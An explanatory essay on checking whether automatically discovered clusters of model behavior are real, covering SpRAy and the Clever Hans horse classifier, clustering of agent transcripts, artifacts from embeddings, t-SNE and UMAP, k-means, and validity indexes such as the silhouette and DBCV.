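# Checking whether automatically discovered model behavior clusters are real

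## What behavior clusters are and what it means for one to be real

A behavior cluster is a group of model outputs that an algorithm has sorted together by similarity, without anyone supplying the categories beforehand. An auditor with fifty thousand answers, failed tasks or explanations cannot read them all, so an algorithm groups them and the auditor reads a few from each group. Auditors usually hope that a cluster marks a strategy, meaning a way of reaching answers that the model actually uses. They need to check this because many common clustering algorithms return groups whatever data they receive.

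### The horse and the copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers, a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering twenty kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that feeds a statistical summary of small image patches to a linear model. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

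The network's output depended mostly on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's output depended heavily on the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a copyright tag from the same online image collection. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

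The researchers first noticed the tag by looking at explanations one at a time, which was slow. They then built Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the explanations, and it found the tag too. It also showed that the neural network was recognizing aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edge of each image to make it square, which is mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. The padding is arguably better evidence of the method's usefulness than the tag, because the researchers had missed it by hand and nobody knew to look for it.

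SpRAy has four steps. The first computes an attribution for each image, a set of scores saying how much each pixel contributed to the model's output. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the output $f(x)$ and works backward through the model. If $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance that has already reached $j$, then neuron $i$ receives

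$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j .$$

The total score stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. These scores can be drawn as a heatmap. Related rules cover the Fisher vector classifier.

The second step shrinks every heatmap to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues summed the scores within each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, which leaves 400 numbers per image. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave qualitatively the same results.

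The third step is spectral clustering. It links each heatmap to its nearest neighbors, producing a network of items in which $w_{ij} = 1$ if $i$ and $j$ are neighbors and 0 otherwise. Let $W$ be the table of these links and $D$ the diagonal matrix holding each item's number of links. The matrix that matters is the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$. As von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, shows, any list of numbers $v$, one per item, satisfies

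$$v^\top L v = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2 .$$

This is zero only when linked items always have equal numbers, so $v$ must be constant on every connected piece of the network. It follows that $L$ has exactly as many zero eigenvalues as the network has separate pieces. To assign items to $k$ clusters, the algorithm takes the eigenvectors of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues, uses them as new coordinates for the items, and runs a simpler clustering method on those. (SpRAy uses a rescaled version of $L$ with the same zero-counting property.)

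Real heatmaps rarely split into pieces with no links between them, so the fourth step is to look for a large gap between eigenvalues. Suppose six items form two triangles, with each item linked to the other two in its triangle. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, and the two zeros count the two pieces. Adding one link between the triangles joins them into a single piece and changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56. Only one zero is left, but the biggest jump, from 0.44 to 3, still comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two groups.

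The eigenvalue gap becomes less distinct as groups overlap. Lapuschkin and colleagues drew numbers from four bell curves centered on 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the four smallest eigenvalues were exactly zero. At 0.4 they were no longer all zero, but the gap after the fourth was clear. At 0.8 there was no distinct gap, although the data still came from four curves. A missing gap is therefore weak evidence that there are no groups.

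The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps had gaps after the third and fourth. The four clusters contained pictures the classifier recognized by horse and rider, by hurdles and other show-jumping scenery, by the tag in portrait format, and by the tag in landscape format. Clustering the raw photographs or the neural network's heatmaps put the largest gap after the first eigenvalue, which means one cluster. So the division only showed up in how the Fisher vector classifier used the pictures.

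The tag accounts for two of the four clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues count four strategies, but there are only three cues here, and the tag probably splits because it lands in a different place on the grid when the picture is upright. Even in this very favorable case, the number of clusters is a poor measure of how many things the model has learned. SpRAy also still needs a human reader. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020), which extends the method to larger datasets, says the original still needed a considerable amount of manual analysis.

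### The same procedure for language models

With language models, the items are usually transcripts of conversations or of an AI agent working through a task with tools. The usual procedure is similar to SpRAy. First, a model turns each transcript, or a short summary of it, into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a second step reduces them to fewer dimensions. A clustering algorithm then groups the resulting points. Finally, a language model reads some members of each group and writes a name for it, such as "apologizes and repeats the same command". Anthropic's Clio groups conversations with its assistant in roughly this way.

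Clustering transcripts differs from SpRAy in two important ways. SpRAy's heatmaps come from the computation of the model under study, whereas a transcript embedding usually comes from another model and reflects features of the text such as topic, language and length. Clustering transcripts is therefore closer to clustering the raw horse photographs, which showed nothing. The clusters are also named differently. In the horse study, people looked at the clusters and worked out what the pictures had in common, whereas a language model produces a fluent name for a transcript cluster whether or not its members have anything in common.

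Tools for transcript analysis often combine grouping with counting. According to its documentation, Docent, a tool from the AI research lab Transluce, surfaces an agent's main failure modes and groups the transcripts that show each one. To measure how common a behavior is, Docent uses judges, which are language models that follow a detailed written procedure to decide whether a transcript shows a behavior such as sycophancy. The result measures how often a judge following that procedure finds the behavior, not how large any cluster is. The two can differ because a judge can find the behavior in transcripts outside a cluster and reject half of those inside it.

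### What three common algorithms count as a cluster

Whether a group exists also depends on how the algorithm defines one. In k-means, the user picks a number $k$ and the algorithm looks for $k$ center points that minimize the sum of squared distances from each item to its nearest center. Each cluster consists of the items that are nearer to one center than to the others. According to *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015), this criterion heavily penalizes large distances inside a cluster but does not take into account whether gaps separate the clusters. K-means handles long or curved groups poorly, according to *Clustering* in the user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library.

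Spectral clustering groups items that are connected by chains of close neighbors and have few links to items outside the group, so two members of a cluster can be very far apart. HDBSCAN defines a cluster as a dense region, surrounded by emptier space, that stays in one piece over a range of density thresholds. It treats items in sparse regions as outliers. The user chooses a minimum cluster size instead of a number of clusters.

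A ball of points with a separate ring around it shows the difference. With two clusters, k-means splits the data along a straight line that cuts through both shapes, while spectral clustering and HDBSCAN, with sensible settings, return the ball and the ring. Separating the ball from the ring doesn't suit every purpose. The ring is not a useful group for anyone who needs the members of a cluster to resemble each other, because the largest distances in the data are between points on its opposite sides.

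K-means can assign a new transcript to the nearest existing center. The scikit-learn guide classes spectral clustering and HDBSCAN as transductive, meaning that they are not designed to be applied to new items, so an auditor using either one has to cluster again or add a separate rule for new transcripts. Either choice affects what it means to say that a cluster reappeared.

### Four claims in one word

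"This cluster is real" can mean at least four things:

- **Separation:** the group stands apart from the rest of the data.
- **Recurrence:** the group returns in new data.
- **Naming:** the group's name describes its members correctly, and does not fit the other items equally well.
- **Strategy:** the model uses a way of reaching answers that matches the group.

Suppose an auditor clusters 1,000 transcripts in which a coding agent failed its task. One group of 60 is clearly separated from the rest, and a language model labels it "stops early after slow tests". Three explanations fit this result.

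In one cluster, all 60 transcripts contain the same long error message because a package server was down on the day they were collected. The shared message makes their embeddings similar, so the cluster is well separated. But the cluster does not reappear in transcripts collected the following week, when the server is back up.

In another, a similar group turns up every week. The auditor reads its 60 members and finds slow tests in only 20. All 60 come from Java projects, whose build logs look alike, and the group recurs because every week's tasks include some Java. Its name is wrong because the language model that wrote it happened to read a handful of transcripts with slow tests.

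In the last story, the name accurately describes a correlation, but the agent has no strategy of giving up on slow tests. It stopped soon after a slow test run in 57 of the 60 transcripts and in hardly any of the other 940, and the pattern holds in later weeks. Slow tests tend to occur in large projects, which fill up the agent's context window, the limit on how much text it can process at once. When the window is full, the software around the agent ends the run. If the auditor makes the tests fast, the agent still stops at the same point.

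If the language model had named the cluster "loses patience with slow tests", the name would have included the strategy claim, and many automatically generated names include a similar claim. Words such as "avoids", "pretends" or "gives up" imply why the model under study did something, and reading a sample of transcripts usually can't establish that.

The claims also do not form a strict hierarchy, because a model can use a strategy without the examples forming a separate group. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier recognized boats in almost all the boat images by the water at the bottom of the picture. When a model uses the same cue on nearly every image in a class, a clustering algorithm has very little to split the class on.

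### Is there a true clustering to find?

Hennig (2015) argues in *What are the true clusters?* that what counts as a true cluster depends on the purpose of the clustering, and that researchers have to say what their purpose is. On this view, data do not have one correct division that a good enough method would recover, although talk of real clusters seems to assume they do.

Hennig gives an example in which the true clusters are ambiguous even though the probability distribution is fully known. The distribution mixes five bell-shaped components in two dimensions. Two of the components share a center, so it has only four peaks. Two of the peaks have no deep valley between them, so with a suitable cutoff it has three regions of high density. The best division into five groups by the k-means criterion also differs from the original five components. Each of these is a defensible answer to what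 the true clusters are, and collecting more data would not show which is right.

This is based on a list of thirteen properties that people may want from clusters, including small distances within a cluster, large distances between clusters, stability, and being easy to describe with few variables. Some of these properties conflict. A dense connected region can be very long, so its members may not be alike, and stability is often easier to get with a few coarse clusters than with many homogeneous ones.

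Hennig also distinguishes constructive aims from realist ones. An auditor who wants to divide 1,000 failures among five colleagues has a constructive aim, and k-means is suitable whether or not the failures have any natural groups. Reporting that a model has a certain strategy is a realist aim, and the auditor must also explain how the strategy would show up in the data. Hennig gives the example of an attitude survey that men and women may answer so similarly that no clusters correspond to sex, even though the categories are still meaningful. Similarly, two strategies that produce the same kind of text will not form separate clusters in an embedding of the text.

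Hennig does not think this makes clustering arbitrary. Researchers choose the question, but their choice must allow for what Hennig, following the philosopher Hasok Chang, calls reality outside our control. If researchers adjust their method after seeing the clusters, Hennig expects them to confirm the result on new or left-out data.

Realists reply that some groupings are better than others, and not only for a particular purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts grouping all samples of zinc with grouping Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar. A realist says that whether a grouping follows a division in nature is a matter of fact, and that scientists can get it wrong. Jade, for example, looked like one mineral but turned out to be two. According to the philosopher Richard Boyd, the properties of a natural kind such as a species keep occurring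 together because some mechanism holds them together, so observations of some members support predictions about the rest.

Boyd's version is attractive for behavior clusters because the computation inside the model is an obvious candidate for the mechanism, and auditors can interfere with it in ways that biologists mostly cannot with species. The tag clusters pass Boyd's test. Their pictures go together because the classifier responds to the tag, and removing the tag weakens the response. In the context window story, the name suggests a mechanism that does not exist.

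But purposes still matter under the realist reply. Carl Craver has argued against Boyd that deciding when two mechanisms are of the same kind involves convention. If a classifier responds to a tag in both upright and wide pictures, someone cleaning up the dataset needs to list one mechanism, but someone studying how the classifier handles position may want to list two. John Dupré, also a realist, accepts that there are countless equally real ways of sorting the same things. Whether a cue is a flaw is a separate question, and Anders and colleagues note that the answer often depends on what people expect of the model and on knowledge of the field. For example, hurdles might be a fair cue in an archive of show-jumping photographs but a bad one on a farm.

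The two sides are closer than they first appear, at least for this use. Hennig is right that an auditor has to say what kind of group they want before asking whether one exists. But once the auditor has specified "a group of outputs that the model produces in the same way", whether such a group exists no longer depends on anyone's purposes, and it may not exist. The clustering algorithm supplies a candidate. *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a blog post from HLRS, the supercomputing center in Stuttgart, discusses a dispute between the philosophers David Watson and Tom Sterkenburg and likewise argues that the algorithm constructs clusters, which someone then has to identify with kinds. The post quotes Watson as accepting that other methods must corroborate the result, for instance by testing whether patients in different disease clusters survive for different lengths of time.

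### Which check bears on which claim

| Claim | Checks that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Separation | Validity indexes, which rate a clustering from the data alone; comparison with null data, made to resemble the real data but to contain no clusters |
| Recurrence | Clustering again after resampling the data or changing the settings; looking for the same group in newly collected data |
| Naming | Giving a reader or a language model only the name and seeing whether it picks out members from non-members; testing the described behavior on held-out data, which played no part in the clustering or naming |
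| Strategy | Interventions that add, remove or change the supposed cue while leaving the rest of the input alone |

A good result in one row is only weak evidence for the rows below it. For example, the package-server group would score well on a validity index, and the Java group would reappear under resampling. An auditor who only needs a sensible way to divide up the reading can stop at an early row, but one who plans to retrain a model because of a cluster needs a good result in the last row.

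Planted clusters are behaviors that someone deliberately puts into the data or the model. They do not fit into the table because they test the method, not a particular cluster. They show how often the whole procedure finds a behavior of a given size, which matters most when an audit finds nothing alarming.

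## How each step of the analysis can produce false clusters

Every step of an audit, from collecting the transcripts to choosing the algorithm's settings, can produce an artifact, meaning a cluster that does not come from the model's behavior. Most artifacts leave a sign that auditors can check for in minutes. They should do this before reading any examples, because almost any cluster seems meaningful after a few vivid transcripts.

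### Where the transcripts came from

An audit often pools transcripts from several prompt templates, dates, graders or products, and each of these leaves traces in the text. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) mixed 5,000 tweets by US senators with 5,000 summaries of congressional bills, embedded them and ran k-means with 25 clusters. Some clusters contained mostly tweets or mostly summaries, even though senators tweet about many of the subjects that bills cover.

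Clustering can group texts by source instead of topic because the distance between two texts adds up every difference between them. Suppose an embedding had only two dimensions, one for topic and one for source. If two topics were 2 units apart and two sources were 6 units apart, a tweet about immigration would be closer to a tweet about taxes than to a bill about immigration, and k-means with two clusters would split the texts by source. Embedding models often learn from batches of text that each come from a single source, which can widen the gap by placing different sources in separate regions.

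To measure this effect, Fan and colleagues pooled bill summaries with newspaper articles, all coded from the same list of 21 policy topics. They compared the clusters with the topics using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how far two groupings agree, with 0 expected by chance and 1 for identical groupings. With one small embedding model, the index was 0.148, and it rose to 0.268 when they removed the information about source from the embeddings. The removal improved the results for all ten embedding models they tried on this pair of sources. In a collection of Swiss court summaries in German and French, the direction in which the embeddings varied most separated the two languages almost perfectly.

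The removal method looks for a matrix $P$ that changes the embeddings $X$ as little as possible while satisfying

$$\mathrm{Cov}(PX, C) = 0,$$

where $C$ is the recorded source. Afterwards no linear classifier can recover the source. The method only works if someone recorded $C$, and it also removes any behavior that goes along with the source. If only one template provokes refusals, erasing the template will erase much of the difference between refusing and complying. It is safer to start by counting.

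Here is a made-up count for 1,000 failed transcripts that came from two prompt templates:

| Cluster | Members | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 2 | 200 | 62 | 138 |
| 3 | 740 | 184 | 556 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

If cluster 1 were unrelated to the template, about 60 × 300 / 1,000 = 18 of its members would come from template A. Instead, 54 do, so the template's wording may be the only reason they were grouped together. Cluster 2 has 62 members from template A, close to the 60 expected by chance, so the template doesn't explain that cluster. The auditor can make the same table for date, grader, source and programming language, and compare the clusters' median lengths.

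A lopsided row does not prove that a cluster is an artifact, since template A may really provoke a behavior. A good follow-up is to cluster the 300 transcripts from template A by themselves. If the 54 still separate from the other 246, the template's wording can't explain the separation, because all 300 share it.

Near-duplicate transcripts can also produce false clusters. An agent that attempts one task forty times may produce forty almost identical transcripts, which form a small, very dense region. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 20 is likely to return that region as a cluster. The cluster then looks like a behavior with forty instances, although all forty come from one task. An auditor can spot this problem by looking for clusters with many members but few distinct tasks, and can test for it by keeping one transcript per task and clustering again.

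### What the representation picks up

Even when all the transcripts come from one source, their embeddings may group them by topic, length or format. An auditor can check for grouping by topic with about twenty pairs of transcripts, half in which the agent does the same thing on different topics and half in which it does different things on the same topic. If the same-topic pairs are closer together than the same-behavior pairs, the clusters will mostly reflect topic.

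Attributions avoid this problem but introduce artifacts of their own. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2026) looks for groups in the SHAP values of three kinds of model trained on the same tasks: a decision tree, a neural network, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees. SHAP values are attributions that divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the input features. The decision tree's attributions grouped by leaf, the endpoint where the tree gives its answer. On data from an Alzheimer's study, XGBoost's attributions formed many subgroups within each diagnosis, while the neural network's showed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease.

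XGBoost's subgroups may fairly describe how XGBoost reaches its predictions, but they are poor evidence that there are that many kinds of patients. The comparison is imperfect because the network could use only the 737 patients with complete records, while the tree-based models could use 2,422. Still, anyone who finds clusters in attributions should check whether a different type of model, or even a copy of the same network with random weights, also produces them.

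Lin and Fukuyama also found a case where expected groups did not appear. A convolutional network recognized handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, but its attributions for six of the ten digits merged into one group. The same pen stroke falls on different pixels in different images, so the attributions do not line up.

### Pass/fail tables and missing values

Some audits cluster tasks by which models fail them. Pass/fail results from five models allow only $2^5 = 32$ patterns, so among 363 tasks at least 12 must share a pattern. Tasks with the same pattern are at distance zero from each other. The silhouette, a validity index that approaches 1 when items are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, will therefore be high regardless of why the models failed. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) reports a silhouette of 0.92 for six clusters of 363 tasks and five models, and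 the largest cluster consists of 162 tasks that all five models failed.

A large group of tasks that every model fails does not need a common cause. If each of five models failed 80% of tasks independently of the others, all five would fail $0.8^5$ = 33% of them, or about 119 of 363 tasks. Any name for such a group, such as "loses track of long conversations", needs evidence beyond the pass/fail table.

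Filling in missing values creates ties in the same way. Another of Saban's datasets covered 18 models and had 55.2% of its entries missing, mainly because twelve models had no results on three of the six benchmarks. Filling each gap with the model's average gave 25 clusters and a silhouette of 0.119, while filling the same gaps with zeros gave 10 clusters and a silhouette of 0.774. The easiest tests are to count the distinct rows before clustering, to fill the gaps in a second way, and to cross-tabulate the clusters against which entries were missing.

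### What t-SNE keeps and what it discards

Many auditors use t-SNE or UMAP to reduce the number of dimensions, usually to two so that they can plot the data. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that such methods are designed to keep close neighbors together, not to preserve all the distances.

t-SNE begins by turning distances into probabilities. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$, the probability that $i$ would pick $j$ as its neighbor is

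$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)} .$$

The width $\sigma_i$ determines how far item $i$'s neighborhood reaches. The algorithm adjusts it until every item has roughly the same effective number of neighbors, called the perplexity, which the user sets. t-SNE then places the items on a plane, computes analogous probabilities from their positions, and moves the points to make the two sets of probabilities match as closely as it can.

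*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance in this formula leaves the t-SNE picture unchanged. This multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. Multiplying all the distances by a constant makes no difference either, because $\sigma_i$ adjusts. Shrinking all the distances in clearly clustered data and then adding a constant to their squares can therefore produce nearly equidistant points that have exactly the same t-SNE pictures.

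For example, suppose two equal groups have squared distances of 1 within a group and 9 between groups. Dividing each squared distance by 900 and adding 1 changes these to 1.0011 and 1.01, so a point is less than half a percent farther from members of the other group than from members of its own. The silhouette drops from 0.67 to 0.004, but t-SNE does not distinguish the two datasets.

By a general theorem, any plot t-SNE can converge to, including one with perfectly separated groups, can also come from points that are arbitrarily close to equidistant. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 points whose squared distances were all within 1% of the same value. By choosing the small differences between those distances, they made t-SNE produce strikingly different plots. They also built a nearly equidistant version of a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was practically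 indistinguishable from that of the original.

This result is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. The disguised data keep the original order of neighbors, so they still contain a faint trace of the groups, which t-SNE exaggerates. Near-equal distances are also normal in high dimensions, because random noise adds about the same amount to every squared distance, and ignoring that amount can be useful. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two true groups in up to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became almost equal and t-SNE still showed both groups. A clear gap in the plot can therefore come from strong groups under a lot of noise or from groups too weak to matter. Comparing average distances within and between the groups in the original embedding shows whether the plot has sharp clusters despite almost equal distances, which is the warning sign.

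t-SNE can also hide real groups. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE displayed as two clusters, and then added a single point at the overall average. The two clusters disappeared. In 2,000 dimensions with one unit of noise in each, two members of a group are about $\sqrt{4000} \approx 63$ units apart, but the center of the group is only about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 45$ units from either. As long as the groups are not too far apart, a point at the overall average is the nearest neighbor of almost everything, so t-SNE pulls everything toward it. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. A plot of the principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, hardly changed.

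They repeated the test on embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles about five topics. Adding 220 artificial points between the groups halved the t-SNE plot's silhouette score, measured against the true topics. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not cause a similar drop, because t-SNE absorbed them into the existing clusters. An auditor therefore can't count on a rare, strange behavior showing up as an isolated point at the edge of the plot.

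### How UMAP compares

UMAP links each item to its nearest neighbors, then arranges the items on a plane by making linked items attract each other and the rest repel. Its attraction is stronger than t-SNE's, which according to de Bodt and colleagues makes its clusters look more compact and pronounced. UMAP did somewhat better than t-SNE in the tests by Bergam and colleagues. The nearly equidistant blood cells gave a similar picture, though with the clusters in different places, and a single added point distorted the result less. But several added points changed the clusters' shapes considerably, and UMAP was extremely unstable on the 200 nearly equidistant points, as t-SNE had been.

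Rerunning UMAP with a new random seed is a common check, but it can miss false clusters. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. On some datasets the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, which a rerun would reveal. But on data from a single three-dimensional bell curve, which has no clusters, UMAP produced almost the same dense and sparse patches every time. The patches came from chance variation in the sample, which a new seed does not change. A better test is to add a little random noise to the embeddings or leave out some of the items before each run. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patches without much harm to the rest of the picture.

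UMAP can do more damage when the clustering algorithm runs on its output. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), a study of a neural network that decodes radio signals, clustering after UMAP gave 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Clustering without UMAP gave 139, which the researchers found easier to interpret. They suspect that UMAP split continuous regions. Easier interpretation doesn't prove that the 139 clusters are real, but an eightfold change in the count from removing one step is a strong warning of false clusters. Clustering both with and without UMAP is an easy way to check for this problem.

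van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, offer a way to find out where the trouble started. They separate the phase in which t-SNE or UMAP decides who is whose neighbor from the phase in which it draws the map. If $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between items $i$ and $j$, the precision of item $i$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{j \text{ in the same group as } i} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j} w_{ij}} ,$$

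the share of its links that stay inside its own group. Although they designed the score to explain missing clusters, it works in the other direction too. If two islands on the map have many links running between them, the gap appeared when the algorithm drew the map.

Biologists have argued for years about whether two-dimensional t-SNE and UMAP plots are useful. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data so much that the plots do more harm than good in exploratory work. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, agree that the distances are wrong but show that the plots can still preserve useful information about neighborhoods and known cell types. Plots of behavior clusters are harder to check than plots of cell types because the auditor usually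 has no known classes to compare them with. It seems best to cluster in the original embedding and use t-SNE or UMAP only to display the result.

### What k-means does with data that have no groups

K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests. Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, tested how convincing those clusters look when the data contain no real ones. They generated several datasets, each with six test scores for 2,000 imaginary people, and used the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters, from 2 to 10.

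| Data | Clusters chosen | Silhouette | Agreement between random starts (adjusted Rand index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no groups | 10 | about 0.135 | 0.33 |
| Bell curve, unrelated scores | 7 | about 0.115 | 0.34 |
| Bell curve, correlated scores | 2 | about 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Real survey of 8,360 students | 2 | about 0.31 | 0.999 |

In the random data, the ten clusters had clearly different average profiles, of the kind that researchers write up as "high on this, low on that". They looked much like the profiles from another dataset into which Pinto and colleagues had built five true groups. What gave the random clusters away was that different random starts produced different clusters. (The five true groups had a silhouette of about 0.82.)

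The correlated scores are more worrying because k-means found exactly the same false clusters in them every time. Cutting a one-dimensional bell curve with variance 1 at its center gives two halves with averages of about −0.8 and +0.8, and the mean squared distance to the nearest center falls from 1 to $1 - 2/\pi \approx 0.36$. Two clusters therefore account for 64% of the variation in data with a single hump. In more dimensions, k-means reduces this distance most by cutting across the direction with the most variance. If six scores all have correlations of 0.5 with each other, the variance is 3.5 in the direction they share and 0.5 in every other, so each random start finds the same cut. With unrelated scores, the variance is the same in every direction, and different starts find different cuts.

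The real survey measured six kinds of anxiety among students in 35 countries, and its two clusters were a low-anxiety half of 4,237 students and a high-anxiety half of 4,123. Pinto and colleagues interpret this as a continuum cut in two. Their simulation shows that a continuum would give the same result, though it doesn't prove that the survey data form one. Agent transcripts could easily form a continuum too, since longer tasks tend to have more tool calls, errors and retries. K-means would split them into a high half and a low half, and a language model might name the halves "persistent" and "cautious".

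One sign that k-means has split a continuum is that one cluster scores higher than the other on nearly every feature. A histogram of the transcripts' positions along the line through the two cluster centers can test for this. It will have a dip in the middle if the groups are separate and a single hump if they form a continuum. When there are many dimensions and few transcripts, the histogram should use transcripts left out of the k-means fit, because the algorithm can find a direction that has a gap by chance.

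### How the analyst's choices add up

Someone who tries three embedding models, four neighborhood sizes, five minimum cluster sizes and five random seeds has 300 results to choose from. If a misleadingly clear result appears by chance in 1% of runs, the probability of seeing at least one is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Runs on the same data are not independent, so the true figure will differ, but keeping only the clearest result still makes the clusters look better than they are. This can happen without any dishonesty, because analysts tend to keep adjusting the settings while the plot looks messy and stop when it looks right.

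A single choice of method can make false clusters look more convincing. When Pinto and colleagues switched to a version of k-means that compares the direction of the score profiles instead of the distance between them, the silhouette for the correlated bell curve rose from about 0.26 to about 0.46, even though the dataset was the same and had no groups. Analysts can also misread plots. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret the distances between clusters in plots that do not preserve them.

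The usual sign that clusters come from the choice of settings is a report that shows one striking picture and doesn't explain why those settings were used. A reader can ask how many combinations of settings the analyst tried and what a typical result looked like. Analysts can make these questions easy to answer by saving every run automatically and showing a run of middling quality next to the best one. If the clusters are visible only in the best run, the settings probably produced them.

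## Validity indexes and the choice of the number of clusters

Analysts often use a validity index to choose between clustering runs or numbers of clusters. Computing one requires no ground-truth labels and usually takes seconds, which makes it useful for comparing clusterings of the same dataset. However, data with no clusters can score well above the usual threshold, so it is a mistake to treat a high value as evidence that the clusters exist, as many reports do.

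### The silhouette

The silhouette starts from single items. Let $a$ be an item's average distance to the other members of its own cluster. Let $b$ be its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, meaning the one for which this average is smallest. The item's silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)} .$$

An item's silhouette is near 1 if the item is much closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, 0 if it is equally close to both, and negative if it is closer to the other cluster. The silhouette of a whole clustering is the mean over all items.

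Take five points on a line at 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9, with the first three in one cluster and the last two in another:

| Point | $a$ | $b$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 2 | 7 | 0.71 |

The mean is 0.73. Moving point 3 into the other cluster would swap its $a$ and $b$ and change its silhouette to −0.70.

The mean silhouette can hide a low score for the cluster that an auditor cares about. If 60 transcripts out of 1,000 form a cluster with an average silhouette of 0.05 and the rest average 0.50, the overall mean is still 0.47. Anyone reporting a small cluster should therefore give that cluster's own average.

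### Three more indexes and the shapes they reward

The Calinski–Harabasz index compares squared distances between clusters with squared distances inside them. Let $W$ be the sum of squared distances from each item to the center of its cluster, and let $B$ be the sum of squared distances from each cluster's center to the overall center, counted once per member. With $n$ items and $k$ clusters,

$$CH = \frac{B/(k-1)}{W/(n-k)} .$$

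For the five points, $B = 43.2$ and $W = 4$, so $CH = 32.4$. A higher $CH$ is better. The total $B + W$ is the same for every clustering of a dataset, so for a fixed $k$ the clustering with the smallest $W$ has the highest $CH$. K-means is designed to minimize $W$, so using this index to compare it with another algorithm favors k-means.

The Davies–Bouldin index uses the spread $S_i$ of each cluster, usually the average distance from its members to its center, and the distance $M_{ij}$ between two centers:

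$$DB = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{j \neq i} \frac{S_i + S_j}{M_{ij}} .$$

Each cluster counts only through its worst neighbor, and lower is better. The five points give $(0.67 + 1)/6 = 0.28$.

All of these indexes reward compact, roundish clusters. Moulavi, Jaskowiak and colleagues, in *Density-Based Clustering Validation*, proposed an index called DBCV for clusters of any shape, as long as each is a dense region with emptier space around it. It begins with a core distance for each item $o$, which is small if $o$ has close neighbors in its own cluster $C$. In $D$ dimensions, with $d(o,p)$ the distance between two items,

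$$\text{core}(o) = \left( \frac{1}{|C|-1} \sum_{p \in C,\, p \neq o} \frac{1}{d(o,p)^{D}} \right)^{-1/D} .$$

The index then replaces the distance between two items by the largest of three numbers: their core distances and their ordinary distance. Using these new distances, it connects the members of each cluster by the shortest possible tree. The longest link in the tree, ignoring links to its end points, measures how sparse the cluster gets. The shortest new distance from the cluster to any other, again ignoring end points, measures its separation. The cluster's score is

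$$V(C) = \frac{\text{separation} - \text{sparseness}}{\max(\text{separation}, \text{sparseness})} ,$$

and DBCV is the average of these scores, weighted by each cluster's share of all $n$ items. Outliers count in $n$, so leaving many items unclustered lowers the result. One drawback for transcripts is the exponent $D$. With hundreds of dimensions, an item's nearest neighbor determines its core distance almost completely, so near-duplicates can make a cluster look very dense.

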